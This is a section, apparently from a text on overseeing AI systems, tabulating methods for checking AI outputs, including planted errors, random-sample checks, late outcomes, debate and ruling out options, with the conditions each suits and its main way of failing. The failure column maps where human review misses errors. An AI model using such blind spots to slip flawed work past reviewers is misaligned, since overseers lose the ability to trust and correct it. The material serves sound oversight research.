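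### Matching methods to conditions

Which method suits a task depends mainly on what kind of ground truth is within reach.

| Method | Conditions that suit it | What overseers can learn | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on checkable tasks | Experts can grade similar, easier work | How to find particular kinds of mistake | The real task contains different mistakes |
| Planted errors | Real errors are rare, and realistic examples are available | Which planted errors they miss | Planted errors are easier to catch than real ones |
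| Truth for a random sample | Experts can check a few outputs at high cost | Their misses and false alarms on real work | The sample contains too few errors |
| Late outcomes | Events eventually settle the question, and the system changes slowly | How old cases turned out | Outcomes arrive for only some decisions, or the system has changed |
| Teaching known weaknesses | Errors cluster in a few situations that people can recognise | Where to look hardest | Reviewers neglect errors outside those situations |
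| Debate | Two equally capable systems can argue from evidence that a judge can verify | Flaws that an opponent points out | The honest side misses the flaw, or the judge does |
| Ruling out options | Answers form a fixed list that divides between specialties | How accurate the system is overall | Specialists make mistakes, or their fields overlap |
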